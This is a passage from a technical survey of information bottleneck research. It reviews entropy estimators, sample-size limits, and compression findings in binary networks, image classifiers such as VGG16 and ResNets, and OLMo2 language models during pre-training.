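The difference between tanh and ReLU that Saxe's group reported therefore also appears when the information is well defined. The compression reported in 2017 was not purely an effect of binning, although at 8 bits it occurs only in the last hidden layer and the output. The three 8-bit neurons in the last hidden layer can hold 24 bits, twice the entropy of the input, so limited capacity did not force that layer to compress.

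Whether a tanh layer compresses depends on how finely the network rounds its activations, even when the measurement adds no error. The layers lost almost no information with 32-bit activations, but with 4-bit activations several tanh layers became distinguishable, and the information plane looked like the original one from 2017. The 4-bit networks were slightly less accurate, so Lorenzen and colleagues inferred that the coarse bins of earlier studies discarded detail that the networks were using.

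They also trained some 8-bit networks on shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs before switching to the correct ones. Accuracy did not improve during the shuffled stage, but the hidden layers gained information about the input and, as a result, about the true labels. A rise in I(T;Y), the usual sign of fitting, can therefore occur in hidden layers without the predictions improving.

On MNIST, a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons did compress slightly at around epoch 1,500. Its accuracy was only about 90% because so little information fits through two neurons. Two networks without this bottleneck, one with four layers of ten neurons and one convolutional, reached about 95% or more, but their hidden layers kept almost all the information about the images throughout training. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the information bottleneck, when computed exactly, is a limited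 tool for analysing deep learning.

The total information in a layer can stay constant while the way the layer stores it changes. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) calculated the average number of neurons an observer must read together to obtain a piece of information about the label. This number is 1 if single neurons are enough, and 1.89 in their example where the label depends on whether two neurons agree. In an MNIST network with eight levels per neuron, it fell during training and from each layer to the next. The full calculation is practical only for layers of up to five neurons, because it has 7,579 terms for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six.

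### Earlier studies of binary networks

Two earlier studies of binary networks had reached different conclusions about compression. Nguyen and Choi (2019), in *Markov Information Bottleneck to Improve Information Flow in Stochastic Neural Networks*, used neurons that output 1 with a probability set by the previous layer, and 0 otherwise. H(T|X) is then not zero, but the hidden layers had only 10, 8, 6 and 4 neurons, so they could calculate the information precisely for the 2017 task. I(X;T) rose during 20,000 epochs of ordinary training, more slowly in the deeper layers, and did not fall afterwards. Adding a penalty on information about the input slowed the rise further. Geiger also sees no compression phase in those plots, though the penalty had a weight of only 10⁻⁴.

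Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, studied deterministic networks whose weights and outputs were all −1 or +1. On the 2017 task, the layers began with little information about the input and showed no separate compression phase. On MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, the layers compressed strongly from the early epochs, while the network was still fitting the labels. Raj and colleagues suggest that neurons with only two levels cannot carry much irrelevant detail, so the network must form compact representations from the start.

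Neither group saw a fitting phase followed by a separate compression phase on the task they shared. The clear disagreement is between the results on the 2017 task and those on MNIST.

Raj and colleagues also found evidence against the 2017 proposal that gradient noise causes compression. Their binary networks never changed from drift to diffusion, and on MNIST the mean and the variation of the gradients declined together. An ordinary tanh network trained on shuffled MNIST labels developed noisy gradients but did not compress. The binary network failed to memorise the shuffled labels, so Raj and colleagues concluded that binary networks resist overfitting, but Geiger expects that larger ones could overfit.

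They reported that the first batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each neuron's sums, lost information about the label. If this step treats all inputs alike, it is invertible and cannot lose information. The apparent loss was probably a measurement error caused by the 30 bins they used for non-binary values.

### How many samples a count needs

Even a finite I(X;T) may be impossible to estimate from the available data. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, examined the usual counting method, the plug-in estimator. If a state occurs n times in N samples, the estimator gives it the probability n/N and inserts this into the entropy formula:

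Ĥ = −Σ (n/N) log₂(n/N).

If every sample has its own state, each n is 1 and Ĥ equals log₂ N, its maximum possible value. This limit is 9.6 bits for 800 samples and 13.3 bits for 10,000, however much information the layer has.

Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated the problem with simulated coin flips. Each sample consisted of D independent flips, which stand for a layer of D binary neurons. They drew 1,000 samples for each D from 1 to 20, with a probability of heads of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and averaged over 20 repetitions. The true entropy is

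H = D · [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)],

so each extra coin adds the same amount. The table gives the values to expect for fair coins, which follow from the estimator's formula.

| Coins (D) | True entropy | Average estimate from 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 bits | 4.98 bits |
| 7 | 7 bits | 6.91 bits |
| 8 | 8 bits | 7.81 bits |
| 10 | 10 bits | 9.15 bits |
| 12 | 12 bits | 9.73 bits |
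| 20 | 20 bits | 9.96 bits |

In the simulations, the estimate began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight coins and then levelled off towards log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Biased coins approach this limit more slowly, because a few patterns account for most of the samples. With p = 0.9, twenty coins have a true entropy of 9.4 bits, but the expected estimate is about 7.7 bits.

Such an error can hide compression almost completely. If a layer's true information fell from 20 bits to 12 in the way the table describes, the estimate would fall by only 0.23 bits.

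For a rule on sample size, Nothnagel and Geiger turned to Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*. Wu and Yang proved that for a variable with K possible values, the plug-in estimator does about as well as the best possible estimator only if N is at least of the order of

K² / (log K)².

A layer of d binary neurons has K = 2ᵈ states. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant factor of 1, the rule requires about 330 samples for 7 neurons, 1,000 for 8, 10,500 for 10 and 2.7 billion for 20. Nothnagel and Geiger concluded that the roughly 800 held-out patterns of the 2017 task are enough for layers of up to seven neurons, and that the 10,000 MNIST test images are enough for layers of up to ten.

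These thresholds are rough because the theorem does not fix the constant. With natural logarithms, ten neurons would need about 22,000 samples. The rule also only compares the plug-in estimator with the best one, so it does not guarantee any particular accuracy. When all K states can occur, a standard approximation for the average shortfall is 0.72(K − 1)/N bits. This gives about 0.11 bits for 7 neurons with 800 samples and 0.07 bits for 10 neurons with 10,000, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If an error of about half a bit is acceptable, around 1.5 samples per possible state are enough.

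### What "exact" means

Nothnagel and Geiger apply the rule to the earlier studies. The 20-neuron layers that Raj's group measured on MNIST have about a million possible states, many more than there are images. In the 8-bit networks of Lorenzen's group, a layer of eight neurons has 2⁶⁴ (about 10¹⁹) possible states. A reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ samples, and even 1.5 samples per state would require more than 10¹⁹ samples.

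This objection is valid for MNIST but not for the 2017 task, a distinction that Nothnagel and Geiger do not make. The 2017 task has only 4,096 possible inputs, all equally likely. Lorenzen and colleagues counted every one, so the frequencies they measured are the true probabilities, however many possible states never occur. If the information measured for a layer is 12 bits, the layer separates all the patterns.

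The MNIST images are only a sample of the digits people might write. Lorenzen and colleagues say they treat the dataset as the whole distribution and do not discuss sampling uncertainty. Their MNIST values are exact for those images but not reliable estimates for handwritten digits in general. Even their two-neuron layer has 65,536 states, so the rule would require about 17 million images.

Ehrlich and colleagues similarly distinguish between training and test data. They mostly analyse the training set, which is finite and can be counted in full, and warn that results from a test set may be biased because it is only a sample. But a claim about generalisation concerns new inputs, so an exact count over the training set cannot settle it.

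Nothnagel and Geiger measured only the held-out patterns on the 2017 task, so they gave up an exact count. They acknowledge that the layers with eight and ten neurons in that experiment fall outside their own rule. Counting all 4,096 patterns would have avoided the problem.

### Compression in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 settings. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (colour images) and the 2017 task. The networks ranged from small stacks of fully connected layers to versions of LeNet5, an early convolutional network. Many settings differed only in weight decay, the penalty on large weights, which was either absent or set to one of ten strengths from 0.1 to 2.

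Only the outputs of the fully connected hidden layers were binary. The weights and the convolutional layers kept full precision. A neuron that outputs 0 or 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent could not update the weights feeding into it. The training therefore used a substitute slope of 1 wherever the neuron's summed input lay between −1 and 1.

Each network trained for 3,000 epochs. Apart from the two wider layers on the 2017 task, Nothnagel and Geiger reported results only for layers small enough to satisfy the sampling rule. They measured compression with a single number,

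ϱ = (highest I(X;T) in training − average I(X;T) over the last 50 epochs) / highest I(X;T) in training.

A layer whose information peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 has a compression factor of 25%. The factor was at least 25% in the large majority of the weight-decay experiments. Stronger weight decay tended to increase compression, more clearly on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets.

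The factor cannot be negative, because an average is never higher than the maximum. Finding some compression everywhere is therefore almost guaranteed, and only its size is informative. A large factor does not show that the network first fitted and then compressed. In the three examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, I(X;T) was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise.

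They suggest that this difference from ordinary networks arises because binary neurons with small random weights already produce many different patterns, so the information starts high. The outputs of ordinary neurons are close to zero at this stage and occupy only a few bins, so a binned estimate starts low.

The three examples also differ from one another:

- On MNIST, the last hidden layer of a network with 96.8% accuracy compressed within the first hundred epochs and ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. This suggests that it had mostly settled on ten patterns, one for each digit.
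- On FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer of a network with 83.0% accuracy compressed for a time and then rose to the level of the layer before it. When two successive layers have equal entropy, the later one is only a recoding of the earlier one, so it may have been redundant.
- On CIFAR-10, a LeNet5 with only 53.3% accuracy lost information about the input faster than it gained information about the label. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that fitting may have started only once compression had stopped, and that this could help to explain the poor accuracy.

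### Compression and accuracy

Nothnagel and Geiger then tested whether the more compressed networks were also more accurate on held-out data. For each group of networks, they calculated the rank correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy, both averaged over the last 50 epochs. The correlation is 1 if networks with higher I(X;T) are always more accurate, and −1 if they are always less accurate. A negative value therefore supports the idea that compression helps. The table shows selected correlations for the last hidden layer.

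| Dataset | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | small LeNet5 | −0.26 (not significant) |
| 2017 task | hidden layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 neurons | 0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | hidden layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons | 0.77 |
| FashionMNIST | bottleneck network | 0.86 |

Of the 19 reported correlations, 12 are significantly positive at the 5% level, 4 are significantly negative, and 3 are not significant. In most cases, then, the networks that kept more information were more accurate.

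The highest value, 0.86, comes from the bottleneck networks, which had a narrow layer of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 neurons just before the measured one. The reported significance levels are consistent with a comparison of 15 networks, three at each width. Two binary neurons have only four states, so a network with a two-neuron bottleneck can predict at most four of the ten classes. Widening the bottleneck almost inevitably raises both the information and the accuracy, so a high value is unsurprising. Leaving out all the groups of bottleneck networks hardly narrows the range, which then runs from −0.76 to 0.77.

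Both signs are possible because a layer can lose two kinds of information about the input. Since T depends on the label only through the input,

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

I(X;T) can therefore fall because the network loses information about the label or because it loses other information about the input. In the four-picture example, grouping the pictures by class and grouping each cat with a dog both removed one bit, but only the second grouping removed information about the label. Nothnagel and Geiger think many of their networks with low information were underfitting, meaning that they had failed to learn the task and had discarded useful information along with the rest.

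The effects of weight decay complicate this relationship. In the FashionMNIST network with a correlation of 0.77, accuracy and information both rose with moderate weight decay and fell when it became stronger. In the MNIST network with a correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay increased the information and reduced accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger call it surprising that regularisation can increase I(X;T), and leave the explanation to future work.

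In the small LeNet5 on CIFAR-10, information either rose or fell steadily as weight decay increased (the paper's text and a figure caption give opposite directions), while accuracy rose and then fell. The same network could therefore show a positive or a negative correlation between information and accuracy, depending on the range of weight decay tested. Weight decay also affects both quantities directly, so even a strong correlation would not show that compression causes better or worse generalisation.

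Nothnagel and Geiger note that their results cover only small binary networks, and only the smallest layers of those. They also acknowledge that one compression factor cannot describe a whole training run, since it is positive even for a layer whose information is rising in the final epochs. A better estimator would extend the analysis to slightly wider layers, but they do not expect one to work for current networks with common datasets. A theorem by Wu and Yang supports this. For a layer with K possible states, even the best possible estimator needs on the order of K/log K samples, a number that nearly doubles with every added binary neuron. A layer of 100 binary neurons would need about 10²⁸ samples.

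## Measuring information in large image classifiers

Exact counting gives reliable results only for layers of about ten binary neurons. The first convolutional layer of VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, outputs 65,536 continuous values for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. For layers of this size, researchers have had to change what they measure. They compare the images in a batch with one another, compress the data before estimating the information, or measure how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output.

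### Why the estimates stay at log N

Goldfeld and colleagues found on MNIST that binning fails in wide layers even with two bins per neuron. A layer of 100 neurons then has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of bins, so nearly every image gets its own combination, and the information estimate for N images stays at log₂ N bits throughout training.

Kernel estimates reach the same limit because distances between layer outputs grow with the number of neurons. Suppose the outputs for two images differ by 0.1 in every neuron. With the noise variance of 0.1 that Saxe and colleagues used, the overlap term for this pair, exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), is 0.61 in a layer of 10 neurons and about 10⁻⁸⁹ in a layer of 4,096. The noise distributions assumed around the two outputs have almost no overlap in the wider layer, so the estimator treats the images as fully distinct.

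A larger noise variance lowers the estimate, but can make it far too low. Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi (2018), in *Dissecting Deep Learning Networks*, used a kernel estimator on networks trained on MNIST. Geiger points out that one of these networks classified 96.9% of the digits correctly, although its last layer appeared to hold only about 1 bit about the label. By Fano's inequality, which links accuracy to information, such accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits. In the convolutional networks, the early blocks stayed high on the vertical axis (label information) throughout training, so the plane could not show how they developed.

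For a noise-free network and a fixed set of N images, the true I(X;T) is usually log N. With noise, it can be much higher. In large classifiers with dropout, Adilova and colleagues estimated I(X;T) to be several orders of magnitude above the logarithm of the number of classes.

Some researchers train a second network to estimate the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, note that one such estimator cannot give a value above the logarithm of the batch size, while the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true information. The results for image classifiers conflict. Geiger reports that Jónsson, Cherubini and Eleftheriou (2020), in *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization*, saw compression in the deep layers of VGG16 from the first epoch and little or none in the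 early layers. Darlow and Storkey studied a ResNet, a network whose shortcut connections carry data past some layers. They saw compression at the end of training, and more of it in the early layers.

### Entropy from similarities between images

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy*, avoid estimating probabilities altogether. They calculate an entropy-like quantity, the matrix-based Rényi entropy, from the distances between the outputs for different images:

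1. Run a batch of N images through the network and record the layer's output tᵢ for each one.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair, exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖²/σ²). It is 1 for identical outputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The kernel width σ sets what counts as distant.
3. Arrange the similarities in an N × N matrix and divide by N.
4. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities.

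Rényi's family of entropies has a parameter α:

S_α = 1/(1 − α) · log₂ Σ λᵢ^α.

As α approaches 1, this becomes −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, the version used in the experiments.

The eigenvalues in effect show how many clusters the images form. If a layer places four pictures far apart, each eigenvalue is ¼ and the entropy is 2 bits. If it places the two cats at one point and the two dogs at another, far away, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the entropy is 1 bit. Partly similar images give intermediate values. Two images with a similarity of 0.5, for example, have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.81 bits.

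Wickstrøm and colleagues compute the joint entropy of images and layer outputs, S(X,T), by multiplying the two similarity matrices entry by entry and rescaling the result. The mutual information is S(X) + S(T) − S(X,T). For the layer that gives the cats one output and the dogs another, it is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, which matches the exact count.

The calculation needs only pairwise distances, so it works for a layer of any size. A theorem also bounds the difference between the sample estimate and the population value, and the bound does not depend on the number of neurons. But the population value is defined by the kernel and is not Shannon's mutual information. On 100-dimensional Gaussian data, where the true mutual information is known, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true values but were not equal to them. The experiments used batches of 100 images, which cap every estimate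 at log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

### How the kernel width shapes the result

An invented batch of ten images from each of ten classes shows how much depends on σ. Two outputs are at distance 1 if their images belong to the same class and at distance 2 otherwise.

| Kernel width σ | Similarity within a class | Similarity between classes | Entropy | Alignment with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.64 bits | 0.32 |
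| 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 6.11 bits | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 4.05 bits | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.40 bits | 0.33 |

The last column gives the alignment between the similarity matrix and an ideal one that has a 1 for every pair from the same class and a 0 for every other pair. Wickstrøm and colleagues choose the width that maximises this alignment for each layer, and smooth it from batch to batch. They search between 0.1 and 10 times the mean distance. All four widths in the table lie within that range, so the choice of width alone could move the entropy from its maximum to almost zero.

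Because the chosen width scales with the distances between outputs, shrinking all outputs by the same factor hardly affects the estimate. The alignment rule also uses the labels to choose the width that makes class structure most visible. Once every class has contracted to a separate point, the matrix has ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Geiger therefore attributes the compression in these experiments to images of the same class moving together and different classes moving apart. The widths settled early in training, so changes in width probably did not cause the later compression. However, the Gaussian test did not check the alignment rule, because it set the width to the median distance.

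### VGG16 on CIFAR-10

On MNIST, a fully connected network showed fitting and then compression with both ReLU and tanh activations. In a small convolutional network, the layers before the output barely moved in the information plane. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that these layers extract the necessary information within a few training iterations.

In their main experiment, they trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of two runs. On the training images, several layers first fitted and then compressed. On the test images, the fitting phase was still clear, but only the output layer compressed. The network correctly classified about 100% of the training images and 90% of the test images.

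This is a problem for the claim that compression makes networks generalise, because such compression would be expected on new images too. If the estimate reflects clustering, the network had probably clustered the training images more tightly than the test images. Early stopping gives another reason to doubt the claim. In the MNIST network, a common rule that ends training after five iterations without improvement on validation data would have stopped training before several layers compressed.

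Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues suggested in their 2019 preprint, *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, that compression may be linked to overfitting. The 2023 version adds that large networks sometimes generalise better after longer training, which weakens the argument from early stopping. The experiments therefore extend the two phases reported in 2017 to a much larger ReLU network, at least for clustering on training data, but they do not support the proposed benefit of compression.

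The estimates mostly satisfy the data processing inequality. On average, information about the input fell from each layer to the next in the MNIST network, and in VGG16 it fell between all but one pair of successive layers. An earlier version of the method multiplied together one similarity matrix per filter, and the product tends towards zero when there are many filters. Jónsson and colleagues found that this version's estimates for VGG16, which has up to 512 filters in a layer, violated the inequality.

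Geiger also notes that, in the newer results, the output layer of both convolutional networks appears to hold more information about the label than about the image, which is impossible for true mutual information. Using different kernel widths for images and labels can produce this result.

Later work has not settled whether such networks compress. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports that the estimated entropy of layers in VGG16 and a ten-layer ResNet rose and then fell over 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports minimal compression in ResNets of 20 to 110 layers, also on CIFAR-10, but it measured only the ten values of the output layer, which provide little evidence about the hidden layers.

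### Compressing the data before measuring

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, keep Shannon's mutual information but estimate it between short codes for the images and for the layer outputs. A smooth, invertible code leaves mutual information unchanged. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a digit. Under the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on a surface with only a few dimensions, so a few numbers are enough to locate each image on it without losing information.

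The method has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. The narrow layer gives a code of four numbers.
2. At each epoch, record every layer's outputs, with a little dropout noise to keep the information finite.
3. Reduce these outputs to four numbers as well. Butakov and colleagues use principal component analysis here, which keeps the directions in which the outputs vary most. It was faster than an autoencoder and not much worse.
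4. Estimate the entropy of each code, and of both codes together, from the distances between neighbouring points. The mutual information is h(image code) + h(layer code) − h(both codes).

Butakov and colleagues tested the estimator on images with known mutual information. They generated pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, where a single pair with correlation r has mutual information −½ log₂(1 − r²), or 1.2 bits for r = 0.9. They used the sampled values to draw rectangles or blurred spots in images of up to 32 × 32 pixels, which preserves the mutual information. With 5,000 samples compressed by autoencoders, a weighted nearest-neighbour estimator came closest to the true values. Without compression, all four classical estimators failed completely.

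The test shows that the method works when its assumption holds, since two or four numbers fully determined each of these images. Butakov and colleagues also proved that compression can destroy any amount of information when the assumption fails. Suppose an image has two pixels, one that varies a great deal but is pure noise and another that varies slightly and determines the label. Principal component analysis with one component keeps the noisy pixel, because that minimizes reconstruction error, and loses all information about the label. Nothing is lost, however, if the discarded part is independent noise.

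MNIST falls between these cases. Earlier work estimated the dimension of its images at about 12 or 13, so a code of four numbers keeps only their main features. The information plane shows how much information a layer's four strongest directions contain about those features. A fall in this measured information may mean that the layer has lost information or moved it into weaker directions.

Butakov and colleagues applied the method to a network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The network is far smaller than VGG16, and they call the setup "toy and small" by present standards. They found that the layers went through several smaller phases of fitting and compression, with no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

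The first switch from fitting to compression came as the loss began to fall faster. This differs from the 2017 account, in which compression happens during a slow period after most of the error has gone. Butakov and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient to establish a link between these phases and the loss. They also leave open whether the original hypothesis holds, and their experiment did not test whether compression improves generalisation.

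### Information that a given decoder can use

Xu and colleagues define information relative to an observer with limited abilities. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader without the key can use none of it. Their V-information replaces the ideal observer of Shannon's theory with a fixed family V of allowed predictors:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Here H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average of −log f(y|t) over predictors f in V, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore T. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the difference is R² times the total variance of Y, where R² is the share of variance that linear regression explains.

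V-information can increase from one layer to the next. In the earlier example, a layer's two digits are equal for cats and different for dogs. The layer has all the Shannon information about the label, but a linear predictor can extract none of it, so R² is 0. If a neuron in the next layer outputs 1 whenever the two digits differ, R² rises to 1. Shannon information cannot increase this way because of the data processing inequality, but the increase in V-information reflects the purpose of a classifier's layers, which is to make the label easier to extract.

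V-information is also easier to estimate. For linear predictors and data of limited size, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the bound on it has no term that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Recoverability in nine ImageNet networks

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, apply this idea to single layers by testing how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. They test patches instead of the full output because a convolutional layer slides its filters over its input and processes one small patch at a time. For example, a layer with 128 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions across 128 channels, turns the 1,152 numbers in each patch into 128.

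For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder that predicts the patch from the layer's output. They then scored the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches).

A recoverability of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than guessing the average patch.

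The experiments tested nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the results for layers whose filters cover more than one pixel.

| Networks | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, AlexNet, DenseNet121 | about 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | 0.79, up from 0.49 in the layer before |

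The decline with depth largely reflects how much each layer has to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, then divided that count by the number of output channels. Recoverability fell as this ratio rose in all eight networks with enough layers to analyse, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.91. Layers with a ratio below 1 had a recoverability close to 1 at any depth. In ResNet50, four layers of identical shape had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, with respective ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6.

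To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights and fed it the same patches. They added four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, for 13 in all. The average difference in recoverability between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and training lowered recoverability in 10 of the 13 networks. They regard differences below about 0.01 as within the uncertainty from the choice of decoder. Five networks have average differences of 0.01 or less in either direction. Of the other eight, training lowered recoverability in six and raised it in two.

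A small average can hide opposing effects. Spiridonov and colleagues copied individual properties of the trained weights into random weights. Copying the directions that the filters respond to raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying how strongly the filters amplify each direction lowered it in all 13, and so did copying how often the neurons are active. In ResNet50, these effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022 respectively, while the overall difference was −0.003.

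So training does not consistently make layers discard more of their input, at least not in a way a linear decoder can detect. This counts against a simple, universal version of the 2017 compression claim. But the study covers only trained networks, so it cannot show whether training has distinct phases, and it does not test whether the lost detail was useful for predicting the label.

A high score also doesn't mean that the network as a whole has kept the information in the image. If earlier layers had reduced every image to its class, a later layer could still score 1 by passing on everything it received. The last layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.75 when it was trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Random weights produced the same average gap between the two networks, so the gap comes from the layers' inputs rather than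 from what the trained weights do to them.

### How much depends on the decoder

In layers that compress their input, wider nonlinear decoders recover more information than the linear decoder, so the published values are lower bounds. The comparison with random weights depends less on the decoder. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the linear decoder with the widest nonlinear one, the difference between trained and random weights kept its sign in 18 of the 20 layers tested.

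Even with the best linear decoder, recoverability can rank two layers differently from mutual information, because R² gives more weight to directions with a large variance. Suppose a patch varies in two independent directions, with variances of 99 and 1. One layer passes on only the first direction and another only the second, each with noise whose variance is a hundredth of the signal's. Both layers transmit ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.3 bits, but their recoverabilities are 0.98 and 0.01.

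Spiridonov and colleagues found such disagreements in a simplified model of ResNet18, with Gaussian patches and no activation function, where they could calculate the mutual information exactly. In three of the four layers they examined, the trained filters transmitted less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits compared with 261. In two of those layers, the trained filters still had higher recoverability at low noise.

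## The information plane of language model pre-training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the last layer's vector determines the prediction. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this prediction task over billions or trillions of tokens.

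In a paper published at ICLR 2026, Conklin and colleagues placed whole language models in the information plane during pre-training. They report that sufficiently large models first fit and then compress, that these models approach the IB bound, and that models closer to the bound score higher on benchmarks. The paper seems to have no published critique yet, but its appendices and several related studies are relevant to each claim.

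### The soft-entropy estimator

Binning every number in every vector takes too much memory at this scale. OLMo2 32B, the largest model whose training the group followed, has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, and a text of 512 tokens produces 512 such vectors in each layer. Conklin and colleagues therefore used soft entropy, an estimator from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It sorts whole vectors by their direction:

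1. Scale each vector to length 1, so that it becomes a point on a sphere.
2. Draw 100 random directions, which serve as bins.
3. Calculate the cosine between the vector and each of these directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Divide the cosines by a small number ε, the temperature, and apply a softmax, exp(cosᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cosⱼ/ε). This gives the vector a share in each direction, and the shares add up to 1.
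5. Average the shares over all vectors in the layer.
6. Take the entropy of the 100 average shares, divide it by log 100 so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average the result over the layers.

To calculate the information about the current token, they repeat steps 5 and 6 for each token, using only that token's vectors, and subtract the weighted average of the resulting entropies from the entropy of all vectors. The values are fractions of log 100, so 0.15 is about one bit.

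The temperature ε has to depend on the model's width, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. With a fixed temperature, the vectors of a wide model would seem to spread evenly over all 100 directions. The group sets ε to roughly 1/√(2d log 100) for vectors of d numbers, which is about 0.005 for OLMo2 32B.

A hypothetical case with two equally frequent tokens shows what affects the estimate. Each token has its own fixed two-dimensional vector, so the vector identifies the token and the true information is 1 bit. There are four reference directions, spaced 90 degrees apart. The first token's vector points along one of them, and ε is 0.5.

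| Angle between the two vectors | True information | Soft estimate | Fraction of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 1 bit | 0.69 bits | 0.34 |
| 90° | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.24 |
| 30° | 1 bit | 0.05 bits | 0.03 |

The estimate falls as the angle between the vectors shrinks, although the vectors still identify the tokens perfectly. Even at 180°, the estimate is below 1 bit because the softmax spreads a single vector over several directions. Conklin and colleagues present their values as comparisons between models on the same texts and do not claim to measure the true entropy of the vectors.

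### Preceding and following tokens

A language model has no separate labels, because the same token is the correct answer at one position and part of the input at the next. Conklin and colleagues treat the current token and everything before it as the input X, and everything after it as the output Y.

They count more than the next token as output because the loss on later predictions also adjusts the vector at the current position. Those predictions depend on earlier vectors through attention, the operation that combines information from different positions.

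Most long sequences occur only once in any collection of texts, so using whole contexts as inputs would usually leave a single vector from which to estimate H(T|X = x). The group therefore cuts the context to its last one to four tokens, and the output to the same number of following tokens. In "the cat sat on the mat", the vector at "sat" has the input "sat" and the output "on" at the one-token level, and the input "cat sat" and the output "on the" at the two-token level. Both levels use the same vector but group it differently.

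Most estimates use 10,000 samples of up to 512 tokens each from C4, a large crawl of the web. Conklin and colleagues consider the results reliable for sequences of up to three tokens. At four tokens, many sequences are so rare that the estimates become noisy.

### The paths during pre-training

The main results concern the OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters (1B, 7B and 32B). Their developer, AI2, publishes checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

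In the 7B model, information about both the input and the output rose early in training. As the loss began to level off, information about the input started to fall and kept falling slowly for most of pre-training. At the one-token level, information about the output stayed about the same, so the model moved left in the plane. The 32B model followed a similar path. Conklin and colleagues interpret this as the two phases reported in 2017. They describe the 2017 information measurements as coming from MNIST, but the task was synthetic.

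The pattern in the 7B model also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, and with text from Tulu (a collection of instructions and responses) and the MMLU benchmark (exam questions).

With contexts of three or four tokens, however, the model lost information about both the input and the output. The group suggests that the text before and after a position is so similar in kind that a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. This explanation is plausible, but it departs from the original theory, in which compression removes information irrelevant to the label.

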